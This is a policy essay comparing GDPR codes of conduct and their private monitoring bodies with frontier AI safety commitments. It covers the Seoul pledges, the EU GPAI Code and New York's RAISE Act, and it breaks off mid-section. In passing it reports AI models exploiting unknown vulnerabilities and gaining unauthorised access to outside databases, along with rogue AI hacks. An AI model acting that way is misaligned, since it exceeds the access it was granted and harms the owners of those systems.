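# Lessons from GDPR codes of conduct for monitoring frontier AI commitments

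## What GDPR codes of conduct and frontier AI commitments are

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. It covers almost every organisation that handles information about people in the EU, from dental practices to advertising networks. Independent public regulators called data protection authorities enforce it. Because the law applies so widely, its rules have to be broad. For example, it requires companies to protect data with security appropriate to the risk, and each company has to work out what that means for its own systems. A GDPR code of conduct fills in such detail for one sector. An industry association writes the code, and a data protection authority approves it. Companies then declare that they will follow it, and a private monitoring body vetted by the authority checks whether they do.

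Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, have committed to testing models for dangerous abilities before release and telling governments about serious incidents. Many have also published safety frameworks, which link particular capabilities or risks to specific tests and safeguards. Some of these commitments are only promises, while others are now legally binding. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025 about the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, treats the GDPR codes as perhaps the closest precedent for that code. How much of the GDPR experience carries over depends on how similar the two arrangements are, and they are similar only in some respects.

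### From draft to monitoring: Articles 40 and 41

Article 40 of the GDPR leaves the drafting of codes of conduct to industry associations that represent controllers (organisations that decide why and how to process personal data) or processors (organisations that process it for someone else, such as a payroll firm). A code must specify how the GDPR applies to the members' work. It may cover pseudonymisation, the protection of children and the notification of data breaches, among other subjects. Regulators and governments may encourage an association to write a code but cannot require it to.

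The association, or code owner, submits its draft to the competent data protection authority, which approves the draft if it finds "sufficient appropriate safeguards". The authority then registers and publishes the code if it covers only one country. For a transnational code, which covers processing in several EU countries, the authority must get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, before approving it. If that opinion is favourable, the European Commission may give the code general validity throughout the EU.

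Unlike ordinary trade-association guidelines, every code must have mechanisms that allow an outside body to carry out "mandatory monitoring" of its members, the companies that have joined it (Article 40(4)). Under Article 41, an accredited body "may" do this monitoring, but Medzini (2021), in *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, points out that the EDPB has read this as a requirement, so in practice a code needs a monitoring body. Article 41 exempts processing by public authorities.

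Accreditation is the data protection authority's decision that a monitoring body meets the four conditions in Article 41(2)(a) to (d). The body must (a) demonstrate its independence and its expertise in the subject of the code. It must (b) have procedures for deciding whether a company is eligible to apply the code, monitoring the company's compliance, and periodically reviewing how the code operates. It must (c) have procedures and structures for handling complaints about breaches of the code, and make them transparent to the public and to the people whose data is processed. It must (d) show that its tasks and duties do not result in a conflict of interests. Conditions (a) and (d) must be met to the authority's satisfaction, which leaves room for judgement. The authority must also submit its draft accreditation criteria to the EDPB, so that a body rejected in one country cannot simply seek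 a more lenient authority in another.

When a member breaks the code, Article 41(4) requires the accredited body to take appropriate action, up to suspending the member or excluding it from the code, and to tell the authority what it did and why. The authority must revoke the body's accreditation if the body no longer meets the conditions for it or if its actions infringe the GDPR.

All of this happens "without prejudice to the tasks and powers" of the authority, a phrase that recurs in both articles. Suppose a cloud provider belongs to a code and loses its customers' data through bad security. The monitoring body can suspend it from the code. The data protection authority can open its own investigation under the GDPR on the same day, and the monitoring body's conclusions will not bind it. But as Medzini reads the law, only the monitoring body can expel the provider from the code or admit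 another company to it. If the authority thinks the body has been too lenient, it has to proceed against the body or show that the provider broke the GDPR and not merely the code.

### Why lawmakers put a private body in the middle

This design is indirect, since the EU could instead have given regulators more staff to enforce data protection law. Medzini, a public-policy scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reconstructed how the EU came to choose it, using 466 documents from freedom-of-information requests and leaked Council papers.

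The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already provided for codes of conduct but left monitoring and enforcement entirely to public authorities. At European level, the regulators' joint working party formally dealt with only three codes. It approved one on direct marketing, downgraded an airline industry text to a "suggested framework" and rejected an anti-doping standard. The Commission said publicly that it was disappointed by how few organisations had applied.

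When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it also asked for the power to write more detailed rules under almost 50 provisions. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, objected. The Cypriot presidency and several delegations argued that codes of conduct, along with the new EDPB, could make many of those powers redundant. Germany proposed that regulators accredit private institutions to monitor companies that followed an approved code. In exchange, regulators could fine these institutions or withdraw their accreditation. On this account, monitoring bodies exist partly because governments and the Commission disagreed over whether the Commission should write the detailed rules, and nobody had first shown that private monitors catch more violations.

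Medzini calls monitoring bodies regulatory intermediaries, meaning that they stand between the regulator and the company, and that the regulator influences the company by controlling them. Data protection authorities have long complained that they lack money and staff. An authority that can supervise one monitoring body, and intervene when that body reports trouble, does not have to supervise every member itself. The intermediary is also supposed to make an industry's promises more believable. To show what happens without one, Medzini describes the Safe Harbor agreement between the EU and the United States, under which American companies certified their own compliance with a set of privacy principles each year. He cites a 2016 study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler of 249 privacy policies, in which almost all the firms misrepresented their adherence, and he attributes this to poor monitoring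 and weak enforcement.

Safe Harbor is the part of this history that most resembles a voluntary AI pledge, and its record is discouraging. It shows that self-certification can fail, but not that an accredited monitor would have succeeded. Medzini acknowledges that each added intermediary is another organisation that industry can capture, or that may neglect its oversight while everyone assumes it is doing the job. He was also writing in 2021, when hardly any GDPR codes were running, so his paper is good evidence of what lawmakers intended but provides almost no evidence of how the codes worked in practice.

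### What AI developers have committed to, and who checks

The oldest joint commitment dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to test the security of their models internally and externally before release and to share information about risks. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same matters came into force, but nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

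A larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged to test models before deployment and, in the strongest clause, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes these commitments as high-level, with no specific guidance on implementation and no oversight mechanism. They are also promises, and anyone who wants to know whether a signatory has kept them must work it out from what the company chooses to publish.

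The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks. A few companies had already done so, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy. On its own, a safety framework is a weak commitment because the company writes and interprets the rules, and can amend them shortly before a release that the old version would have delayed. Only the company and any outside evaluators it invites check whether it complies. But the frameworks have become more important because legislators have since built on them.

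The EU did so with the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Soder and Prović explain that the Code's safety chapter adopts the idea of the company framework and makes it more specific, for instance by requiring developers to set risk thresholds in advance and use them to decide whether to deploy, add safeguards or halt.

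Despite its similar name, the Code differs from a GDPR code in who drafted it and who monitors it. Thirteen independent experts, rather than an association, led the drafting. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process, and more than 1,000 participants joined. The Code has no accredited private monitor because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Code does call for external evaluations in some circumstances, but these are part of a developer's own risk assessment, and the evaluators have no power to suspend anyone.

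In the United States, the binding law comes from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The guide says California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that the state's capacity for verification is lagging.

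California has started to build something closer to the GDPR model, with a class of publicly recognised private checkers. In September 2026 the governor signed two further laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they set criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations and create a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. The reports of the two laws describe who may audit, but mention no duty on a frontier developer to submit to an audit.

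New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act becomes binding on 1 January 2027. Amendments earlier in 2026 brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports, and the attorney general can sue. Both are new to this work. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

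The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* offers a concrete example of each kind of commitment:

- **Evaluations.** No later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.
- **Incident reporting.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
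- **Safety framework.** A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. By this the Act means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

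The last of these makes the company's promise a legal duty without the state having to write its content. A large developer that departs from its own framework violates the Act. Medzini warned data protection authorities against treating every breach of a GDPR code as a breach of the law, as New York now does with frameworks. He thought companies would lose their reason to join the codes, which would then stop working. His concern doesn't apply directly in New York, because large frontier developers there must have a framework. The likelier effect of the New York rule seems to be that they will avoid putting anything demanding in it.

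### Where the comparison strains

GDPR codes were meant to help large numbers of small firms comply with the law. Article 40 requires regulators to encourage codes that take account of the needs of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, and a shared code spares each small firm the cost of interpreting the law alone. Hardly any frontier AI developers are small firms. Soder and Prović report that the drafters of the GPAI Code's safety chapter expected it to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any one time, though the AI Act's initial threshold, based on the computing power used in training, would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025. New York reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars.

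With so few companies, the regulator has less need of a go-between, and a private monitor would risk more by acting against a member. A body funded by fees from several hundred firms can afford to exclude one. If it has seven members paying equal fees, each exclusion costs it a seventh of its income, and if the largest member pays the most, excluding that member costs it more. Confidentiality is also harder to protect. New York's office must publish yearly information on incidents in anonymised and aggregated form, but in an industry this small, informed readers will often guess which company it concerns. Not every GDPR code is made for small firms. Two early transnational codes cover cloud services, a market with some very large companies, so they are a better guide to AI than the rest.

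Frontier AI also changes faster than the data processing that GDPR codes cover. A firm processes its payroll or customer records in much the same way from one year to the next, so a GDPR code can stand for years with periodic review, and its approval has no expiry date. A frontier developer may replace its main model within months, so a monitor on a yearly cycle would often be examining a model that the company had already retired. The new model may also be able to do things that nobody thought to test for in the old one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after California passed its law, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had until then been hypothetical. New York's timetable allows for some of this change. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, publish any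 material change within 30 days with a justification, and normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Secrecy is harder to handle for frontier AI than for data protection. A GDPR monitoring body may see a member's security arrangements or commercial contracts, which ordinary confidentiality clauses protect reasonably well. But evidence that a frontier developer has properly tested whether its model helps with biological weapons may itself show people how to get that help. The RAISE Act lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, national security and trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. These precautions are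 sensible, but they remove much of the information that outsiders would need to notice a lazy monitor. Article 41(2)(c) requires transparency only about complaints procedures, which are useful only if someone knows that something went wrong.

The most important difference between GDPR codes and AI commitments is the law behind them. Every GDPR code spells out duties that its members already have under the GDPR. If a company leaves the code, or the monitor fails, the GDPR still applies in full and an independent authority can still enforce it. The legal backing for AI commitments varies widely. The White House and Seoul commitments have no statute behind them, the GPAI Code is backed by the AI Act, and the American state laws cover only what falls within their definitions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 53 did not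 apply to a hack involving OpenAI, a gap that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards as a mistake. New York's Act might miss a similar case, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Act's other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, are narrow. A private monitor could still check a promise that goes further than the law, but if the company refused to correct a violation, the monitor would have no regulator to refer the case to.

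## Getting codes approved and companies to join

A monitoring body has no work until a regulator has approved a code and companies have joined it. Under the GDPR, each step can take years, but the EU's code for general-purpose AI models went from a first call for participants to signatures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in about twelve months. Uptake of the GDPR codes and the AI code is hard to compare because the published totals variously count codes, register entries, cloud services, companies and signatures.

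### How many GDPR codes exist

Under the 1995 directive, only one of three EU-level codes was approved in more than twenty years. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the first results were no better. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019), complained that there was still no approved EU-wide code and that the few national ones fragmented the market. The Polish data protection site GDPR.pl suggested that the authorities had been waiting for the EDPB's guidelines on codes and monitoring bodies, adopted only in June 2019, and then had to write local requirements as well. The first three approved codes it found were for advertising in Spain, IT in the Netherlands and lawyers in Slovakia.

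The Belgian authority approved the first EU-wide code, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, on 20 May 2021, according to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*. The French authority, CNIL, soon approved a second cloud code, written by the trade body CISPE. In its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the European Commission still counted only two EU-wide codes, both for the cloud, and six national ones.

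The EDPB's public register, *Codes of conduct*, now gives a much higher total. In mid-2026 it had 39 items, but at least seven are decisions by national authorities on what they require of monitoring bodies, and one German code, on how long credit agencies may keep people's data, appears twice. Without these, the register has three transnational codes and at least 26 national ones. The third transnational code is new since the Commission's count. EUCROF, a federation of contract research organisations, wrote it for companies that run clinical studies on behalf of drug makers.

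The 26 national codes come from ten countries. Austria has seven, including codes for accountants and internet providers, and Italy has four. Five of the 26 cover notaries or public bodies, such as a Portuguese port authority and Danish parish councils. These five have no monitoring body because the GDPR does not require one for public authorities. The remaining codes, about twenty, can serve as evidence about private monitoring.

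The Commission probably undercounted national codes because authorities registered them late. It took its figure of six from the register, which now lists at least fifteen national codes dated before June 2023, a year before the Commission's count. The register dates each code by its approval, which may be years before anyone added it. EDPB entries for nine national codes appear next to website notices from January 2026, which suggests they were added around then, although eight of the codes date from 2020 to 2022. Similarly, the entries for the Belgian notaries' code and four Italian ones appear next to notices from autumn 2024, shortly after the Commission reported. Much of the apparent increase from six to 26 is therefore probably old codes being added to the register.

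Even regulators disagree on the total. The April 2026 map in CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026) shows 21 codes, three of them transnational. It omits six of the seven Austrian codes and all the Portuguese and Danish ones, but includes a Spanish insurance code and a French retail code that CNIL had marked as "upcoming" in January. Together, the register and the map list at least 28 national codes. The map shows no Slovak code, so either the Slovak bar's code has lapsed or CNIL missed it too.

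The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after leaving the EU. In October 2024, its Information Commissioner's Office approved the country's first code, written by the Association of British Investigators for private investigators.

### How long approval takes

The clinical research code has the best-documented timeline. EUCROF submitted it to CNIL in March 2021, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. It chose CNIL because many contract research organisations are based near France and because the authority knows the health sector well. CNIL sent a draft decision to the EDPB almost three years later, on 5 February 2024. The EDPB took only four and a half months to adopt its *Opinion 12/2024 on the draft decision of the French Supervisory Authority* (2024), on 18 June, and the EDPB register dates the approval to 12 September 2024. The code still needed an accredited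 monitor. It became fully operational on 29 January 2026, as the law firm Bird & Bird reports in *The EUCROF Code of Conduct for organisations involved in clinical research*, four years and ten months after EUCROF submitted it.

Most of that time passed at the national stage rather than at the EDPB. EUCROF presumably spent some of the three years revising the code, so CNIL may not have caused the whole delay. The published text, EUCROF's *Code of Conduct for Service Providers in Clinical Research* (2024), is 90 pages long and is labelled "Version 1 Draft 14".

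The EDPB's requests for changes show some of what careful review achieves. The draft allowed a research organisation to anonymise patients' data at the end of a contract. The GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data, whichever the client chooses, so the EDPB told CNIL to have the reference to anonymisation removed. Without that change, companies could have followed an approved code and still broken the law. The draft's rules on reusing data for research also left out the GDPR's special conditions for health data, which datenschutz notizen found surprising in a code about clinical trials.

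Other requests were about detail. The code told research organisations to replace patients' names with pseudonyms, and the EDPB wanted it to specify random sequences with no recognisable pattern. A pseudonym built from a patient's initials and date of birth, for example, would be easy to reverse. The EDPB also objected that the code relied too heavily on information security management systems, which protect the organisation that holds the data, whereas the GDPR's security rules are meant to protect the people the data describes.

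An industry federation had worked on the draft with a regulator for three years before it reached the EDPB. The draft let the monitor approve an applicant, with or without conditions, but had no provision for rejecting one. The EDPB asked for that provision to be added, and for applicants to be required to supply detailed documents proving that they complied with the whole code.

### Why there are so few codes

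The European Commission reports that businesses see great potential in codes of conduct as a cheap compliance tool for their sector. But businesses and other stakeholders say codes are held back by burdensome requirements, including the need to set up an accredited monitoring body, by too little engagement from data protection authorities, and by slow approval. Some delays arose because the authorities were debating the same questions in their work on guidelines. The Commission accepted much of this criticism, called for clear timelines, and told authorities to collaborate with associations while the associations are still drafting their codes.

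SRIW, the German self-regulation association to which the monitoring body SCOPE Europe belongs, says in its *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) that industry is willing to write more codes but faces overly complex procedures and expectations that are ambiguous or too strict. Transnational projects can stall before review begins because it is unclear which country's authority is responsible. SRIW would let the code owner choose. It also objects to sending minor or even editorial updates back to the EDPB, and it wants regulators to routinely count adherence in a company's favour. At present, joining a code can help a company show compliance and may lower any fine it receives, but neither benefit is guaranteed.

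The advertising association IAB Europe (2024) likewise asked for simpler drafting and more help from authorities. It also wanted them to recognise its Transparency & Consent Framework, which websites use to record visitors' choices about tracking, as a transnational code. The Belgian authority had fined IAB Europe over that framework in 2022. Industry bodies know best how burdensome an application is for them, but what they call excessive strictness may sometimes be a regulator refusing to approve a practice it considers unlawful.

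In an Austrian case published by Jusline, associations challenged the authority's refusal to approve parts of their code. The authority argued that a code must be precise enough to apply generally to the people it governs, and that it could not approve provisions that contradicted the GDPR or left too much open to interpretation. In March 2020, the associations objected to the authority's reliance on the EDPB's 2019 guidelines, given when they had submitted the code. Both sides had a point, since vague rules are of little use to members or monitors, but it is hard on an association to draft a code for one standard and have it judged by another.

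SRIW's main proposal would settle such disputes in industry's favour by requiring authorities to approve a code unless they found that it conflicted with the GDPR. EUCROF's anonymisation clause would still have failed, because it conflicted with the text of the law. But a clause that was merely vague would pass, since vague rules rarely conflict with the law. The proposal would probably produce more codes, and more of them would be difficult to monitor.

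Authorities also disagree with one another. In February 2022, the Spanish authority approved a code for clinical trials by Farmaindustria, the country's pharmaceutical association. It then debated a planned EU code for the same field with other authorities, particularly which legal grounds allow a company to process trial data. According to Covington & Burling's *The Spanish AEPD publishes statement*, the authority promised to defend the grounds in the Spanish code, but added that the code could be adapted if the EU text differed. The law firm had helped the European pharmaceutical federation develop the EU code, which does not appear on CNIL's map of April 2026. A company considering a national code in a field where an EU code is planned has good reason to wait, since it might have to redo the work.

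Staff shortages must explain some of the delay. The European Commission notes that only five data protection authorities considered their staffing adequate, and that Germany's authorities alone received 32,300 complaints in 2022. Authorities have to deal with complaints but can postpone reviewing a draft code.

This has led to little reform. In May 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 40 so that codes would also take account of the needs of small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones. The amendment would not speed up approval or make a monitoring body cheaper.

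### Services, companies and firms that could have joined

By the end of 2025, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct had passed 1,750 "declared adherent services", according to *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* (2025), published by its monitoring body, SCOPE Europe. SCOPE Europe also monitors the Dutch Data Pro Code, which is for smaller companies that process data on behalf of others. *Two Years of Monitoring the Data Pro Code* (2025) reported 21 adherent companies. The first figure is more than eighty times the second, but it counts services rather than companies, so the two don't show how much more popular one code is than the other.

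A cloud company declares its services one by one, and a large provider may sell storage, databases, e-mail and dozens of other products as separate services. SCOPE Europe's announcement does not give the number of companies behind the 1,750 services. Fifty companies would average 35 services each, while 300 would average fewer than six. The total can also grow when an existing member adds services, without any new company joining. And a company can have many adherent services while leaving out the one that handles the most sensitive data.

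Whether it is better to count services or companies depends on the purpose. Customers need a list of services, since a hospital choosing a cloud database needs to know whether that database is covered. The number of companies, and how much each pays, matters more for judging whether the monitor depends on a few large members for its income. Both counts help in estimating the monitor's workload, because services from one company often share the same security arrangements, which a monitor can check once. Neither count shows how much of Europe's cloud market follows the code, which would require the members' share of sales or of stored data.

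The Dutch figure of 21 companies is easier to interpret and less flattering, at fewer than one new company a month since the Dutch authority accredited SCOPE Europe in 2023. SCOPE Europe describes this as "a strong and ongoing commitment", but does not say how many firms are eligible. The code is open to the many small Dutch software suppliers, hosting firms and similar businesses that handle data for their customers. Even if only 2,000 were eligible, 21 would be about one per cent. Participation would be easier to judge in Spain's pharmaceutical industry. Farmaindustria's more than one hundred members account for practically all prescription medicine sales in the country, so the share of them that follow its code would be meaningful, though membership alone does not make a company an adherent.

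Companies that do join seem to want something to show their customers. The EU Cloud, CISPE, EUCROF and Data Pro codes are for processors, whose clients are legally responsible for choosing a careful supplier. A drug maker, for example, has to check any research organisation it hires, and the EDPB expected EUCROF's code to simplify those checks. In comments published by TenTelemed, Yoanni Matsakis of EUCROF's task force described turning trust and transparency into "competitive advantages". SCOPE Europe has started to recruit through the Cloud Security Alliance, an association whose members already deal with security standards, and the first company joined the EU Cloud code this way in 2025.

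Codes face competition for this role. CIPL's *The GDPR's First Six Years* (2024), a report by a think tank that works with industry, lists codes as part of the GDPR's unrealised potential. It also says that certifications, such as those from the standards body ISO, already build trust between businesses and shorten the checks before a contract. A GDPR code may therefore bring few additional customers to a supplier that has an ISO certificate. Small firms in particular use another substitute, the Commission's ready-made contract clauses.

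Customers probably wouldn't push AI developers to join a safety code in the same way. A hospital whose cloud provider loses patient records faces legal problems itself. A business that buys access to a language model has much less reason to care whether the developer properly tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons, because the victims would mostly be other people. Some buyers, such as governments or banks, may ask anyway. But for commitments about catastrophic risk, the pressure to join has to come mainly from regulators, insurers or public opinion.

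### How the GPAI Code was written and signed

For the GPAI Code, the pressure came from the AI Act. Neither the Council nor the European Parliament had proposed a code of practice for AI models. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed what they saw as untested rules for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act behind closed doors.

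The AI Act comes close to making self-regulation mandatory. A company that declines to sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Under the GDPR, a company that stays out of a code has nothing extra to prove, and there is no fallback if nobody writes a code for a sector.

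The AI Office invited participants to help draft the code on 30 July 2024. It received 427 submissions in a first consultation and set up four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on aspects of systemic risk. The groups' unpaid chairs produced drafts in November, December and the following March, with a round of comments after each. The code grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. By the third, the groups' sections differed so much in style that the Commission published them separately. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, published their assessments that the code was adequate. The duties it covers began to apply the next day.

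AI developers had more access to the chairs than anyone else. The chairs held dedicated workshops with them, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and four plenary meetings at which few could speak. This is defensible because only the developers could sign the Code and they knew most about the technology. They also had no veto, since the chairs did not need consensus and adopted some rules that many participants opposed. An industry association drafting a GDPR code can hardly overrule participants like this, because it works for the companies that will have to follow the code. Still, the chairs knew that a code without signatures would fail, and developers were able to sign within three weeks of publication because the text already took account of what they would not accept. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much this weakened particular rules, partly because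 the chairs must keep the drafting details confidential until July 2030.

Twenty-six companies signed in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. The AI Act provides for the opposite kind of partial signature, in which a developer whose models pose no systemic risk can leave out the safety duties. The Commission nevertheless accepted xAI's choice and said that the company would have to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. GDPR codes can also let members choose what they commit to.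 A research organisation that joins EUCROF's code specifies the classes of service it wants covered, and the rules are mandatory only for those.

### Why AI companies signed faster

The small size of the field must have helped. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so the chairs could hold workshops with all of them, which is easier than persuading thousands of Dutch software firms one at a time. But the EDPB's register gives this explanation only mixed support. It includes codes for concentrated industries, such as Dutch electricity and gas network operators and German credit agencies, but also codes for Austrian accountants and Poland's many small medical practices. Perhaps a small field makes it easier to reach every company but isn't necessary for getting a code approved.

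It also makes each refusal matter more. Hardly anything changes if one accountant stays out of the Austrian code, but Meta's refusal to join the GPAI Code means that one of the world's largest AI developers has made none of the code's commitments, and signatures from small companies can't make up for that. Most of the 26 signatories are not among the few providers the safety chapter was designed for, and signing that chapter requires little of a company without a model that poses systemic risk.

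Government-run drafting probably explains more of the difference in speed. EUCROF had to write its code, submit it, revise it for CNIL, revise it again for the EDPB and then get a monitor accredited. The AI Office gave the GPAI chairs legal advice as they wrote and then assessed the result, so it could raise objections early. It also had no private monitor to accredit. This saved years, but the review was less independent than CNIL's and the EDPB's reviews of EUCROF's code, because the AI Office had helped to produce the document it was assessing.

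The most plausible reason for signing promptly is to avoid the extra scrutiny of companies that do not sign. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while others can expect more requests for information. For a company about to come under a new law with an untried regulator, signing was an easy way to reduce uncertainty. Yet Meta and xAI faced the same prospect and chose otherwise. The threat of more paperwork seems to be enough for companies that mind the rules only a little, but not for one that strongly objects to a rule and can afford lawyers to defend its own approach.

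All three explanations applied to the GPAI Code at once, so this case alone does not show how much each one mattered. The AI Office chose the same drafting process for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which concerns far more companies. Uptake of that code should be a better test of how much the small number of companies mattered for the GPAI Code.

The Seoul commitments already provide a partial comparison. The field was similarly small and governments convened the companies, but no law penalised anyone for staying out. Sixteen companies signed at the summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, so a legal threat is not needed to get signatures. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. These included Anthropic,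 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Samsung, both signatories, were not on METR's list.

### What signature counts leave out

Meta published a safety framework but refused to sign the GPAI Code, while Mistral signed the Code without having published a framework. Ranking the two companies by published frameworks would therefore give a different order from ranking them by Code signatures, and neither ranking measures how carefully they test their models. Meta may also comply with the AI Act by other means, as the law allows.

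A larger problem with comparing these figures to GDPR membership is that companies qualify for each list in a different way.

| Arrangement | Count | Unit | How a company gets onto the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct, end of 2025 | more than 1,750 | services | It declares a service adherent and the monitoring body accepts it |
| Data Pro Code, 2025 | 21 | companies | The monitoring body assesses the company and accepts it |
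| GPAI Code, summer 2025 | 26 | companies | It signs a form committing it to follow the Code |
| Seoul commitments, 2025 | 20 | companies | It makes a public pledge |

Under a GDPR code, the monitor checks that a company qualifies before listing it. AI companies are listed as soon as they sign, and any checking comes later. The 21 Dutch companies have therefore already satisfied a monitor that they meet their code's requirements, while the 26 signatories of the GPAI Code had only promised to meet theirs. If the AI Office had asked for evidence of compliance first, the list in August 2025 would surely have been much shorter, and perhaps empty, since the duties had not yet begun to apply.

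A more useful register of AI commitments would name the models each commitment covers, as the EU Cloud code does for services. Otherwise, readers can't tell from a company's signature whether the commitment covers its newest model or one it uses only internally. The register would also record which chapters each company had accepted and when an outsider last examined the evidence. For the Seoul signatories, it could link to each company's safety framework or note that there is none.

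## Writing commitments that an outsider can check

A monitor can check a commitment only if its wording makes clear what would break it. If a developer promises to "test its models thoroughly before release", it could run one test one afternoon and claim to have kept the promise, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise. Data protection regulators encountered this problem in the industry codes they received under the 1995 directive, and their approval criteria now cover how rules are worded.

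### What regulators require of a code's text

The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 1/2019 require a code owner to show that the code meets a need of its sector, helps companies apply the GDPR, specifies what the law means for their work, contains sufficient safeguards and provides for effective monitoring. The code must also define exactly which data processing it covers. If it deals with only part of the law, it must make clear to the public that a member could follow the code and still break other parts of the GDPR.

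For a monitor, the most important criterion is that a code must add something to the law. Its rules have to be "unambiguous, concrete, attainable and enforceable (testable)", and the Board notes that unsuccessful drafts under the old directive regularly just restated the law. For example, a code requiring online shops to keep customer data "no longer than necessary" would repeat the GDPR and leave the monitor to decide what is necessary. The monitor could check a rule that shops must delete abandoned shopping baskets after 30 days. The guidelines recommend using the sector's own terms and giving examples of both best practice and unacceptable practice.

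The requirement that rules be attainable can work against the others. Because every member must be able to meet the standard, an association may be tempted to set it at the level of its weakest member. The guidelines partly counter this by calling for stricter rules for high-risk processing, such as the large-scale use of children's or health data.

The code owner must also describe how monitoring will work, for instance through regular audits, reporting duties, complaints procedures and sanctions. These arrangements must be testable too, and the owner must explain why they are feasible.

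In their comments on the draft guidelines, *EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines* (2019), SRIW and SCOPE Europe wrote that the four adjectives "perfectly reflect the core" of what codes are about. Monitoring bodies have an interest in clear rules, since vague ones invite disputes with members. But SRIW later pointed out that when competitors agree on detailed rules, competition authorities may suspect them of exchanging information they should keep to themselves. It asked the European Commission to clarify when such exchanges are lawful. The risk would be greater for AI if a handful of developers agreed among themselves on when to delay a release. Having independent experts draft the rules, as they did for the GPAI Code, probably reduces this risk.

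### One duty in the EU Cloud Code

Under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, a company that processes data for someone else must tell its customer about a data breach "without undue delay". Any delay matters because the customer has its own deadline. A hospital normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of its patients' records to notify the data protection authority, and it may not learn of the breach until its cloud provider reports it.

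Section 5.13 of the EU Cloud Code of Conduct's *EU Data Protection Code of Conduct for Cloud Service Providers* (2020) sets out the cloud industry's version of this duty. This text was published eight months before the Belgian authority approved a revised one. The section's opening prose requires the provider's contract to commit it to helping customers with their own notifications. The provider's security measures must enable it to detect, mitigate and report a breach, and should cover every stage of an incident, from planning to learning lessons afterwards. The provider must notify each affected customer within the time stated in the contract, and in any event without undue delay.

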